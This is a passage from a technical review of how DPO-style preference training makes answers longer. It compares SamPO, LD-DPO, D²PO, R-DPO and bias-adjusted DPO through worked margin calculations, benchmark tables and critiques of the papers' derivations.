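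The number of token terms being compared can plausibly affect how long the model's answers become. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of every alternative at that point, including ending the answer. Training on a chosen answer of 300 tokens therefore makes stopping slightly less likely at 299 points, while training on a rejected answer of the same length makes stopping slightly more likely at those points. The extra terms from longer answers lengthen the model's answers when the longer answer is chosen and shorten them when it is rejected. SamPO should weaken both effects.

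Later in training the log-ratios are no longer zero, and extra tokens do change the margin. The direction depends on the signs of the log-ratios:

| Typical token log-ratios | If the chosen answer is longer | If the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in both answers | Margin rises | Margin falls |
| Negative in both answers | Margin falls | Margin rises |
| Positive in chosen, negative in rejected | Margin rises | Margin rises |

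Lu and colleagues describe the pattern in the first row, where rewards are overestimated for long chosen answers and underestimated for short ones, so the gradient weight favours pairs with short chosen answers. Pairs with long chosen answers gain weight only in the second row, where those answers' rewards are underestimated. The second-row pattern is common because the implicit rewards of both answers often fall during training.

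SamPO's effect on the weight varies in the same way. In the original example, it raises the weight of the long-chosen pair from 0.40 to 0.45. In the variant from the first section, where every chosen token has a log-ratio of −0.005 and every rejected token −0.01, DPO's margin is −0.05 and its weight is 0.51. SamPO's expected margin is +0.05 and its weight is 0.49, so it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one and slightly lowers the pair's weight. In both cases, SamPO reduces the number of chosen tokens in the gradient from 300 to 100, a much larger change than the one in the weight.

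### Training on long-chosen and short-chosen pairs

To demonstrate the effect of length, Lu and colleagues extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from a 61,000-pair version of UltraFeedback. The chosen answer is always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B, a supervised fine-tuned model, on each subset and on the full dataset, first with DPO and then with SamPO.

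Based on the subset sizes, at least 27,000 of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs (44%) favour the shorter answer, so the longer answer wins in at most 56%. The dataset leans mildly towards longer answers, although these counts do not show how large the length gaps are.

The results come from five benchmarks, all scored as percentages. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and IFEval has 541 instructions that a program can check were followed. PiQA tests physical common sense with two options per question, MMLU tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether the model recognizes true statements.

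| Training pairs | Method | GSM8K | IFEval | PiQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 40.56 | 37.17 | 81.39 | 55.53 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| Chosen longer | DPO | 41.24 | 37.89 | 81.28 | 55.86 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| Chosen longer | SamPO | 42.61 | 38.01 | 81.18 | 55.86 | 36.11 | 50.75 |
| Chosen shorter | DPO | 34.50 | 6.00 | 77.09 | 54.87 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
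| Chosen shorter | SamPO | 41.70 | 33.93 | 81.18 | 55.50 | 36.35 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | DPO | 42.61 | 43.76 | 81.77 | 55.85 | 35.86 | 51.97 |
| Full dataset | SamPO | 42.68 | 44.12 | 81.28 | 55.80 | 40.15 | 52.81 |

When DPO was trained on pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, its average score fell to 40.59, about 9 points below the starting model. More than two thirds of that fall came from IFEval, where the score dropped from 37 to 6. Some IFEval instructions set a minimum length, such as more than 400 words, and a model that had learned to answer very briefly would fail them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell by 4 points on PiQA, which only requires choosing between two options.

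SamPO prevented the collapse. After training on the same short-chosen pairs, the model averaged 49.73 with SamPO, 9 points higher than with DPO. This is almost the same as its average before training, though its IFEval score fell and its GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores rose.

The imbalance in the gradient is a simpler explanation for the collapse than underestimated rewards, to which Lu and colleagues attribute it. Every pair in this subset has more rejected tokens than chosen ones, so DPO always pushes down more tokens than it pushes up. The probability freed by pushing a token down can go to poor text as easily as to good text. After many such updates, a general loss of ability would not be surprising. SamPO pushes equal numbers of tokens up and down, and the collapse disappears. Since both methods used the same pairs, the data alone cannot have caused the collapse.

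The long-chosen subset offers less support for Lu and colleagues' claim that its overestimated rewards degrade performance. DPO averaged 50.99 with this subset, which is higher than the starting model. That is lower than DPO's result with the full dataset, but the full dataset has more than twice as many pairs. SamPO scored slightly below DPO on the same subset, so removing the supposed overestimate brought no gain.

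SamPO's lead of 0.84 points on the full dataset is also unreliable, because two DPO runs on the same data differed by almost as much. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B with DPO on UltraFeedback, it averaged 51.97 in this experiment and 52.80 in their main comparison. SamPO scored 52.99 in the main comparison, a lead of only 0.19 points.

Lu and colleagues also plotted the implicit reward on a common test set during training. With DPO, training on the long-chosen subset gave a curve similar to the one for the full dataset, while the curve for the short-chosen subset collapsed. With SamPO, training on the short-chosen subset produced positive rewards. These curves are harder to interpret than the benchmark scores, because a model trained only on pairs where the shorter answer wins will tend to misrank test pairs where the longer answer wins. If the SamPO curves show SamPO's sampled margin,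 they also sum over fewer tokens than the DPO curves.

The experiment doesn't settle whether DPO lengthens answers even without bias in the labels, as Lu and colleagues propose, because the labels in each subset are as biased as they can be. They also report no answer lengths for these runs. A more direct test would combine the two subsets so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, match the length gaps on both sides, and measure the length of the trained model's answers. If DPO still lengthened them and SamPO didn't, that would be good evidence that the loss itself is a cause.

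### Length averaging and top-K selection

Since SamPO's expected margin depends only on the two means, one might ask why it needs random sampling. Lu and colleagues considered averaging first. Plain averaging divides each sequence log-ratio by the answer's length, which makes the margin tiny: 0.002 in the example pair. They therefore multiplied the averaged margin by the mean length of the two answers, and called the resulting method DPO-SANorm. Its margin is

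β · ((chosen length + rejected length) / 2) · (mean log-ratio of chosen − mean log-ratio of rejected)

They also tried replacing the random draw with a top-K selection, which keeps the m tokens with the largest log-ratios from each answer. For the example pair, the rules give these values:

| Rule | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| SamPO (expected margin) | 0.2 | 0.45 |
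| DPO-SANorm | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Top-K selection | 0.3 | 0.43 |

DPO-SANorm matches DPO here only by coincidence. In general the two margins differ whenever the lengths do.

Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B on UltraFeedback with each rule. Besides the five benchmarks, they used AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 open-ended questions. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one written by GPT-4, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

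| Model | Benchmark average | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.69 | 5.09 | 9.99 | 262 |
| DPO | 52.80 | 10.66 | 15.02 | 372 |
| SamPO | 52.99 | 11.77 | 17.60 | 339 |
| DPO-SANorm | 52.40 | 9.21 | 14.53 | 283 |
| Top-K selection | 52.25 | 10.65 | 14.34 | 341 |

Lu and colleagues conclude from DPO-SANorm's lower scores that sampling is the better strategy. They argue that averaging removes the variance among tokens, while sampling preserves it. The 3-point difference in length-controlled win rate may well be real, since it is larger than the spread of about 1 point that they found across random seeds with another model.

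The explanation is less convincing. Sampling preserves only random variation from one draw to the next, which carries no information about which answer is better. DPO-SANorm also differs from SamPO in its scale. It multiplies the difference in means by the mean length of the two answers, which is 200 tokens in the example, while SamPO multiplies it by the shared length of 100. For this pair, switching from SamPO to DPO-SANorm has the same effect on the expected margin as doubling β. A larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model, which could account for both the shorter answers and the lower win rates. Isolating the effect of sampling would require a run that uses averaging with the shared length as the scale, and Lu and colleagues do not report one.

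DPO-SANorm also limited length far better than SamPO, even though SamPO was meant to solve that problem. It removed 81% of the lengthening that DPO had caused, compared with 30% for SamPO. A developer who mainly wants shorter answers could reasonably prefer DPO-SANorm, although it scored about half a point lower than SamPO on the five benchmarks and 3 points lower in length-controlled win rate.

Top-K selection equalizes the token counts but makes the comparison depend on length again, because it includes every token of the shorter answer but only the most favourable tokens of the longer one. If the token log-ratios in both answers are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, neither answer has an advantage before selection. But the best 100 of 300 tokens would have a mean of about 0.11, which at β = 0.1 would shift the margin by 1.1 in favour of the longer answer.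 R-DPO's length term would add about the same amount, with the same sign, for the 200 extra tokens at α = 0.005. Top-K selection may therefore include an accidental length penalty, which would fit its answer length of 341 tokens.

Top-K selection scored close to DPO, and Lu and colleagues conclude that random selection works better. One likely reason is that, in a long chosen answer, top-K selection keeps reinforcing the tokens whose probability has already risen most, and the remaining tokens get no direct training signal from that pair.

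## How does LD-DPO discount the extra part of the longer answer, and how do the methods relate?

SamPO randomly drops tokens throughout the longer answer. LD-DPO (length-desensitized DPO), from Liu and colleagues, keeps full weight on the longer answer's tokens up to the length of the shorter one and reduces the weight of the rest.

### The tail weight

The shared length m is again the token count of the shorter answer. LD-DPO counts the first m tokens of each answer in full and multiplies the log-probability of every later token by the tail weight α_LD, a setting between 0 and 1. The longer answer's log-probability becomes

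(sum of log π over the first m tokens) + α_LD · (sum of log π over the tail)

Multiplying a token's log-probability by α_LD is the same as raising its probability to the power α_LD, which is how the paper writes it. At α_LD = 0.5, a tail token with a probability of 0.25 counts as if its probability were 0.5. The shorter answer has no tail, so the discount doesn't apply to it. If both answers are equally long, neither has a tail, and LD-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

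With α_LD = 1, LD-DPO is DPO for every pair. With α_LD = 0, it ignores everything after the shared length. In the running example, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 over its first 100 tokens and +1 over the remaining 200, and the rejected answer has −1. If the discount applies to the log-ratios, α_LD = 0.5 gives the chosen answer 2.5 instead of 3, and the margin is 0.1 · (2.5 + 1) = 0.35. This lies exactly halfway between DPO's 0.4 and the 0.3 that the first 100 tokens of each answer give, because

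LD-DPO margin = α_LD · (DPO margin) + (1 − α_LD) · (margin on the first m tokens)

Liu and colleagues motivate the discount by splitting the probability p of each tail token into two factors. They call p^α_LD "other preferences" and p^(1−α_LD) "verbosity preference", and LD-DPO removes the second factor. These names are a modelling decision, since the formula removes the same fraction of the log-probability from every tail token, whether the token belongs to filler or to the last line of a proof. They find that α_LD = 0 isn't the best setting, and take this as evidence that the tail also contains preferences worth learning.

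The discount also makes an answer's implicit reward depend on the other answer in the pair, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score. The chosen answer in the example has an implicit reward of 0.25 against a 100-token answer and would have 0.3 against a 300-token one. As with SamPO, the derivation of DPO's optimal policy therefore doesn't apply.

### The argument from answer probabilities

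Liu and colleagues justify LD-DPO with the argument from answer probabilities outlined in the first section. They take the derivation from *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), by Feng, Qin and colleagues. With P_chosen and P_rejected for the probabilities of the two answers, the derivatives of the loss are

- with respect to P_chosen: −β · σ(−margin) / P_chosen
- with respect to P_rejected: β · σ(−margin) / P_rejected

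and the size of the first divided by the second is P_rejected / P_chosen. Liu and colleagues infer from this ratio that DPO mostly pushes up a long chosen answer and mostly pushes down a long rejected one, and they attribute the verbosity to the first case.

The ratio can be enormous. If every token in the example pair has a log-probability of about −0.1 (a probability of about 0.9), the chosen answer's log-probability is −30 and the rejected answer's is −10, so the ratio is e^20, or roughly 485 million. If that number described the forces in training, the rejected answer would have almost no influence on this pair.

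Training adjusts the model's parameters. The factor 1/P cancels in the gradient with respect to those parameters, as the first section showed, so both answers have the same coefficient.

If we differentiate with respect to log P instead of P, the ratio is exactly 1 for every pair, whatever the lengths. A conclusion about training can't depend on whether we write the loss in terms of P or log P. The original ratio is misleading because it compares equal *absolute* changes in the two probabilities, and a training step has no tendency to change both by the same absolute amount. For example, adding 10^−14 to e^−30 increases it by about 11%, while adding the same amount to e^−10 has a negligible effect.

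The cancellation also invalidates an inference that Liu and colleagues make in an appendix. They work out how the two derivatives grow or shrink as the probabilities change, and infer that longer training data make the parameters update faster.

So the derivation alone does not establish a length bias in DPO. LD-DPO can still work, because it changes the gradient in a way that has nothing to do with the ratio. When the chosen answer is longer, the bracket becomes

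∇ log π(first m chosen tokens) + α_LD · ∇ log π(chosen tail) − ∇ log π(rejected)

At α_LD = 0.5, each of the 200 tail tokens in the example counts half, so the upward push counts as 200 tokens instead of DPO's 300. At α_LD = 0, it counts as 100, and the two sides balance as in SamPO.

### Log-probabilities measured on UltraFeedback

To support the argument, Liu and colleagues measured log P_chosen − log P_rejected on the UltraFeedback pairs. For Llama3-8B-Instruct under DPO, this difference depends strongly on the lengths of the two answers, and the dependence weakens steadily as α_LD falls. In training runs of Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO, the difference is below zero when the chosen answer is longer and falls further as the length gap grows. The pattern reverses when the rejected answer is longer. With α_LD = 0, the difference is above zero for a larger share of the pairs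 than under DPO.

These plots leave out the reference model. Liu and colleagues say that the difference reflects the implicit reward, but the implicit reward is a log-*ratio*, and the reference model also gives long answers low probabilities. At the start of training, every DPO margin is zero, however far apart the raw log-probabilities are. The plots therefore confirm that long texts are improbable and that counting fewer tail tokens makes the sums less dependent on length. Neither finding bears on whether DPO favours long answers. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities would have made the plots much more useful. Shao and colleagues come closer to that with their measurement of the loss, described in the first section.

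The plots give a useful estimate of how improbable a typical tail is. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, going from DPO to α_LD = 0 raised the average difference by 18.37 when the chosen answer was longer and lowered it by 13.68 when the rejected answer was longer. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the figures were 19.66 and 14.01. Apart from any differences between the training runs, these are the average log-probabilities of the tails with the sign reversed. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger shifts for Llama2-13B-Chat as greater sensitivity to length. But a model that predicts the same text less well would show larger shifts even if DPO affected both models equally, and the shift for Llama2-13B-Chat is only 7% larger when the chosen answer is longer.

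### Which model's probabilities to discount

The margin is 0.35 if α_LD applies to both the trained model and the reference model. Liu and colleagues write the discount only for the trained model's probability, and their derivation doesn't mention the reference model.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in its open training library TRL, also doesn't specify which model computes the log-probabilities of the "verbose" tokens. The library offers LD-DPO through a setting called `ld_alpha`, which is off by default. A value of 1 applies no weighting, and a value of 0 masks the tokens beyond the shared length.

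The choice matters a great deal. If only the trained model's probabilities get the discount, the tail contributes

α_LD · log π(tail) − log π_ref(tail) = α_LD · (log-ratio of the tail) − (1 − α_LD) · log π_ref(tail)

The last term is new. It is positive because log π_ref(tail) is negative, so it raises the margin when the chosen answer is longer and lowers it when the rejected answer is longer. R-DPO's length term has the same effect, but it counts the tokens, while this term measures their improbability under π_ref.

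In the example, the reference model's log-probability for the 200-token tail is about −20, close to the averages that Liu and colleagues measured. With β = 0.1 and α_LD = 0.5, the new term adds 0.1 · 0.5 · 20 = 1 to the margin, raising it from 0.35 to 1.35. The gradient weight drops from 0.41 to 0.21. R-DPO would add the same amount to the margin at α = 0.005. A one-sided discount would thus combine LD-DPO with a length penalty that the developer never chose, and that penalty would grow with β or the discount.

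Developers can tell whether their implementation discounts both models or only the trained one by checking the margins before the first update. If it discounts both, every margin is zero, whatever α_LD is. If it discounts only the trained model, margins are positive for pairs with long chosen answers and negative for pairs with long rejected answers. TRL logs the average margin, in which these positive and negative values partly cancel, so the check needs a batch where the chosen answer is always longer.

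### Discounting only one of the two answers

Liu and colleagues argue that verbosity comes mainly from raising the likelihood of long chosen answers. If so, discounting only the chosen answer should remove most of it. They tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct by applying the discount to the chosen answer, to the rejected answer or to both. Discounting the chosen answer and discounting the rejected one affect different pairs, because only the longer answer in a pair has an extra part to discount.

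| Model | AlpacaEval 2, tokens | Share of lengthening removed | MT-Bench, tokens | Arena-Hard, tokens | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 326 | – | 255 | 470 | 38.28 |
| DPO | 393 | 0% | 323 | 560 | 40.21 |
| Discount on chosen only | 352 | 61% | 302 | 526 | 43.39 |
| Discount on rejected only | 351 | 63% | 283 | 523 | 42.23 |
| Discount on both (LD-DPO) | 308 | 127% | 247 | 485 | 44.00 |

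The share of lengthening removed refers to AlpacaEval 2. There, the two discounts shortened answers by 41 and 42 tokens separately and by 85 together, which is nearly the sum. On Arena-Hard, they shortened answers by 34 and 37 tokens separately and by 75 together (the paper prints 55 for the combined reduction, but its own averages differ by 75). Liu and colleagues conclude that the method needs both discounts, and these results support that conclusion.

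But the same results are evidence against their explanation. Discounting long rejected answers was as effective as discounting long chosen ones on AlpacaEval 2, and it cut almost twice as many tokens on MT-Bench. Making long chosen answers more likely can't be the main cause of the verbosity if nearly half of the effect comes from pairs in which the long answer was rejected. Hugging Face also says that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely, which gives rejected answers a larger role than their explanation does.

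The result for the rejected answer is also surprising. Lowering the probabilities of a long answer's tokens makes stopping slightly more likely at each point along it, so weakening that effect should lengthen answers, but they became shorter. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discount redirects training towards the short chosen answer. This might happen because, under DPO, the model can separate such a pair by slightly lowering the probabilities of hundreds of tail tokens. The pair's margin then rises, its gradient weight falls, and the short answer gets little further support. With a discounted tail, the model has to separate the answers mostly within the shared length, which includes the point where the short answer ends.

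A one-sided discount would explain the result more simply. Pairs with long rejected answers would start at a negative margin, so training would concentrate on them. With the average tail for Llama3-8B-Instruct, such a pair would start with a gradient weight of 0.66, compared with 0.29 for a pair with a long chosen answer. This would also help explain why the full method produced shorter answers than the starting model. This doesn't prove that Liu and colleagues left the reference model undiscounted, but anyone replicating the work should report which version they used, because the choice could change what the ablation means.

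### Token weights and margin shifts

All these methods fit into one formula. Each token t of an answer gets a weight w_t, and the pair may get a shift that doesn't depend on the model being trained:

margin = β · (weighted sum of chosen log-ratios − weighted sum of rejected log-ratios) + shift

The weights enter the gradient through the margin and through the bracket, where they scale each token's contribution. A shift enters only through the margin, so it changes the pair's overall contribution but not the relative contributions of its tokens. DPO sets every weight to 1 and the shift to 0. R-DPO keeps those weights and adds a shift of α for each extra token. SamPO, in expectation, lowers the weights evenly across the whole longer answer, while LD-DPO lowers them only for the tokens beyond the shorter answer's length.

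For the example pair, where the rejected answer's weights are 1 throughout, the settings compare as follows.

| Method | Weight, first 100 chosen tokens | Weight, last 200 chosen tokens | Shift | Margin | Gradient weight | Total push, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 120 / 40 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 59 / 20 |
| SamPO (expected) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 45 / 45 |
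| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 83 / 41 |
| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 43 / 43 |
| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0.5, trained model only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.21 | 41 / 21 |

The last column multiplies the gradient weight by the sum of the token weights in each answer. R-DPO halves the push on both answers, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1. SamPO and LD-DPO with α_LD = 0 both balance the two sides. SamPO reduces the weight of the early tokens, where the log-ratios in this example are largest, while LD-DPO keeps those tokens at full weight and discards the end of the longer answer. LD-DPO therefore loses less useful information from the pair when preferences mostly concern how an answer begins, but SamPO sometimes samples a deciding error that comes late in a long answer.

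The margins are of little use for judging how the methods affect length, because they describe a single pair, while in a dataset long answers sometimes win and sometimes lose. We can instead use a hypothetical dataset in which every pair has one answer of 300 tokens and one of 100. Before the first update, we subtract the total downward push from the total upward push and average over the pairs. If the result is positive, training reinforces more tokens than it suppresses, which should favour longer answers by the argument about stopping in the previous section.

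| Method | Longer answer wins 50% of pairs | Longer answer wins 60% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | +20 |
| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0.5 | 0 | +10 |
| SamPO, or LD-DPO with α_LD = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | −46 | −26 |
| LD-DPO, α_LD = 0.5, trained model only | −23 | −13 |

This count is crude because it treats every token gradient as equally strong and describes only the first step, but it separates the causes that the methods can address. If the labels show no preference for length, even DPO is balanced, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that the token sum amplifies a length preference in the data but doesn't create one. SamPO and LD-DPO reduce this amplification but don't remove the preference. When annotators prefer long answers, the first 100 tokens of the winners will often look like the opening of a long answer, for example by promising ten steps, and the long answer continues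 at the point where the short one stopped. Those tokens still count, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that the model learns nothing about length.

R-DPO directly counteracts the bias towards longer answers by shifting weight to the pairs in which the short answer won. This works whether the lengthening comes from the annotators or from the loss. But the shift applies even when nothing needs correcting, so with balanced labels R-DPO pushes towards shorter answers, while SamPO and a two-sided LD-DPO stay neutral. Park and colleagues' third explanation is that the implicit reward extrapolates to answers longer than any in the data. This is harder for all three methods to address, because each changes only how the model learns from the existing pairs. R-DPO's optimal policy does penalize every extra token at any length, though training seems to stop well short of that optimum.

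A method can combine a token weight with a shift, and a one-sided LD-DPO would do so unintentionally. Giving the two parts separate settings would let a developer weaken the amplifier without also choosing a length penalty.

### Weights that depend on position

LD-DPO's weights drop in a single step at the shared length. Temporal-decay DPO (D²PO), which Shao and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, lowers its weights smoothly from the first token. The token at position t, counting from 0, gets the weight γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Shao and colleagues also considered linear, polynomial, step and cosine decay, and chose exponential decay because it was simple and worked well. Two of the D²PO authors also worked on LD-DPO.

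They wanted to concentrate on the tokens that matter most, not only to control length. Besides the taper in divergence described in the first section, they found on 1,000 samples that models predict late tokens more confidently than early ones, with probabilities of up to 0.9. They reason that there is more to gain from improving the early tokens. However, the taper shows where DPO-trained models changed, and a token that the context almost determines has little room to change under any loss. DPO may already adjust such tokens very little, and a decay may add less than the taper suggests.

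The decay limits the influence of length because an answer's weights cannot add up to more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98, an illustrative value, the limit is 50. In the example, the chosen answer has a total weight of 49.9 and the rejected one 43.4, so the chosen answer is three times as long but has only 15% more weight. The margin is 0.13 and the gradient weight is 0.47. For two answers of 500 and 1,000 tokens, the totals are practically identical. For short answers, such as those of 76 and 80 tokens typical of the HH dialogues, the totals still rise with length.

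D²PO's weights depend only on a token's own position, so an answer gets the same score whichever answer it is paired with, unlike in LD-DPO. But D²PO discounts late tokens even when both answers are equally long and length can't distort the comparison. In the example, the last token of the chosen answer has a weight of 0.002, so if a solution goes wrong at that point, the pair provides almost no training signal about the mistake.

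Shao and colleagues analyze this trade-off theoretically, treating text generation as a series of decisions with a reward at each token. They judge the trained policy by its total undiscounted reward and split its shortfall from the optimal policy into three parts. Two come from the mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted evaluation, and both vanish at γ = 1. The third is the shortfall in discounted reward. A decay therefore helps only if it reduces the third part by more than it increases the other two combined, and whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

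The decay seems to have helped in Shao and colleagues' experiments. D²PO beat DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, and they report no loss of general ability on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. These benchmarks measure judged quality and accuracy, so the results don't show how much of DPO's lengthening the decay removes.

Shao and colleagues compare the token weights of D²PO, DPO, SimPO and SamPO in a diagram, but they show SamPO incorrectly. Their diagram keeps the weights up to the length of the shorter answer and drops the rest, which is LD-DPO with α_LD = 0. In SamPO, Lu and colleagues draw tokens from the entire answer. A developer who implemented SamPO from the diagram would therefore get LD-DPO instead, and the two methods give different expected margins for the example pair (0.2 and 0.3).

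Other variants use different weights. The attention-based method whose Arena-Hard results appear in the first section weights tokens by attention instead of position or length. TRL's `sigmoid_norm` option uses SimPO's length normalization, which gives every token a weight of one over the answer's length. This is the plain averaging described in the previous section, so the option needs a much larger β than ordinary DPO to produce margins of a similar size. TRL can also weight whole pairs in the style of WPO, a 2024 method that uses the trained model's length-normalized probabilities to imitate learning from the model's own answers. This weight multiplies a pair's loss without changing the balance between its tokens or shifting the margin, so it complements the length corrections but doesn't replace them.

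Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues found in *REFA* that length normalization can create its own length problem, because models trained with it can satisfy the objective by cutting low-quality answers short without learning from their content. They propose a loss that needs no reference model and also controls the probability of a structural token. This correction targets one token whose meaning is known in advance, rather than spreading a weight over hundreds of ordinary tokens.

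## Can the length correction be learned from the preference data?

The developer chooses the strength of the correction in R-DPO and LD-DPO, while SamPO sets it by always comparing equal numbers of tokens. Bias-adjusted DPO (*BA-DPO*; Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimates the strength during training. It treats the preference for long answers as a bias in the annotators' judgements and fits a parameter for that bias together with the model. But the fit needs an assumption that preference pairs can't supply, so the strength of the correction remains partly a choice.

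### A bias parameter for each annotator

The developer first specifies an attribute that a program can read from the answers. An answer has δ = 1 if it has the attribute and δ = 0 otherwise. For length, Ferrara and colleagues set δ = 1 if an answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. If neither answer is that much longer, both have δ = 0.

Annotator k has a bias θ_k and judges an answer by r + θ_k · δ instead of its reward r. This idea comes from BARP, a 2024 model by Ferrara, Bonchi and others for ranking items from biased comparisons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that BARP closely recovered the evaluators' biases on synthetic data.

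The policy should maximize r alone. The bias term doesn't involve Z(x), which therefore cancels as it does in DPO:

margin = β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + θ_k · (δ of chosen − δ of rejected)

The loss is again −log σ(margin), and BA-DPO with every θ_k at zero is ordinary DPO.

Replacing δ with the token count and every θ_k with the same fixed number α gives R-DPO. Choosing α therefore means assuming that every annotator overvalues each token by α.

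The two methods also differ in how the shift depends on length. With θ = 0.8, BA-DPO gives the running example (300 chosen tokens against 100 rejected ones) a margin of 1.2 and a gradient weight of 0.23, the same as R-DPO with α = 0.004. If the chosen answer had 150 tokens and the rejected one 100, BA-DPO would still add 0.8, but R-DPO would add only 0.2.

MultiPref, the dataset that Ferrara and colleagues used for length, is somewhat more consistent with the constant shift. It has 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, not counting ties. Among pairs that meet the 1.5 threshold, the longer answer wins 73% of the judgments, or 0.99 in log-odds. The log-odds are 0.91 with a threshold of 1.25 and 1.05 with a threshold of 3. If annotators overvalued every token equally, the log-odds should rise much faster with the threshold, unless the very long answers were also worse.

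### The gradients

For the model, the gradient has the same form as in R-DPO, so the shift changes only a pair's gradient weight.

Each pair pushes the bias parameter θ_k up in proportion to the pair's gradient weight when annotator k chooses the longer answer, and down in the same way when the annotator chooses the shorter one. Pairs whose answers are similar in length have no effect on θ_k. The parameter settles when the upward and downward pushes are equal.

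Suppose that the model hasn't moved yet, so the shift is the entire margin. If the longer answer wins 73% of the time, the pushes balance when

0.73 · σ(−θ) = 0.27 · σ(θ), which gives θ = log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99.

This offline estimate needs no training. At that value, pairs won by the long answer are weighted 0.27 and pairs won by the short answer 0.73, so the two groups have equal total influence on the model.

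The learned shift θ adapts to the bias in the labels, which a fixed α cannot do. In the previous section's hypothetical dataset, DPO's upward push on tokens exceeded its downward push by 20 when the longer answer won 60% of the pairs. This excess is zero when θ is at its balance point of 0.41. If each answer wins half the time, θ stays at zero and BA-DPO is the same as DPO, whereas R-DPO at α = 0.005 would push towards short answers in both cases.

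### Pooled, per-annotator and shared-mean versions

Many datasets don't record who judged each pair. For these, the pooled version uses a single θ for all annotators. If the identities are available, the naive per-annotator version trains a separate θ_k for each annotator. The shared-mean version sets θ_k = θ_mean + ε_k, where θ_mean is shared by all annotators and ε_k is annotator k's deviation from it.

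The naive and shared-mean versions can represent the same biases, but the shared-mean version learns the mean much faster. Suppose m annotators contribute equal shares of the data. In the naive version, each θ_k receives a gradient only from its own annotator's judgments, which are 1/m of the total, so the average of the θ_k moves at 1/m of the full rate. The shared mean appears in every annotator's margin, so it receives a gradient from all of them. Under plain gradient descent it moves m times as far per step, or 227 times as far on MultiPref.

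Ferrara and colleagues train the parameters with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. They estimate that this reduces the factor to about 3.5, but the naive version still lagged. In runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the naive version reached a mean of 0.42 and removed 17% of DPO's lengthening, while the pooled version reached 0.79 and removed 51%. Assigning the judgments to annotators at random barely changed the naive result (0.44 and 16%), which suggests that the cause is the slow mean rather than anything about individual annotators.

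The deviations hardly affect the trained policy, because its input doesn't include who judged a pair. They are more useful for auditing annotators. On a dataset with artificial biases, the learned parameters correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher.

### Shared bias and real quality predict the same votes

Suppose that two annotators judge the same long and short answer many times. Annotator 1 picks the long answer 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. Annotator 2 picks it half the time, a log-odds of 0. In the BA-DPO model these log-odds equal q + θ_k, where q is the long answer's reward minus the short one's. At least three explanations fit:

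| Explanation | q | θ_1 | θ_2 | Effect on the optimal policy's odds for the long answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| The long answer is somewhat better | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Multiplied by 148 |
| The long answer is much better | 1 | 0 | −1 | Multiplied by about 22,000 |

All three predict the same votes, so collecting more votes can't distinguish them, but they lead to very different policies. θ_1 − θ_2 is 1 in every row, so we can infer from the votes that annotator 1 favours length more than annotator 2 does, but not which of the two, if either, is unbiased.

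Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general. Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer with the attribute, and subtracting c from every θ_k, leaves all predicted votes unchanged. The data determine the differences between annotators' biases, provided that a chain of jointly judged pairs connects the annotators and each pair has one answer with the attribute and one without. The data don't determine the mean bias, so the votes can't be used to distinguish longer answers being better from all annotators being biased towards longer answers.

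The result also applies to R-DPO. If a developer trained α together with an unrestricted policy, a change in the policy's reward per token could offset any change in α, so the DPO loss cannot determine the right value.

The 1.5 threshold creates a small exception. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100, 150 and 225 words in all three possible pairs. The longer answer gets the same shift θ each time, but the reward difference between the longest and shortest answers is the sum of the two smaller differences. Adding the log-odds of the two smaller steps and subtracting the log-odds of the direct comparison therefore leaves θ. The theorem holds when length is defined relative to the other answer only if the data contain no such triangles of comparisons, although Ferrara and colleagues consider it unaffected by that definition. Triangles probably matter little in MultiPref, which averages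 about two comparisons per prompt. An estimate of θ from triangles would also depend entirely on the bias being the same at every ratio above 1.5.

### Anchoring to the reference model or to a target

Since the votes leave c open, something else has to fix it. Ferrara and colleagues offer two anchors.

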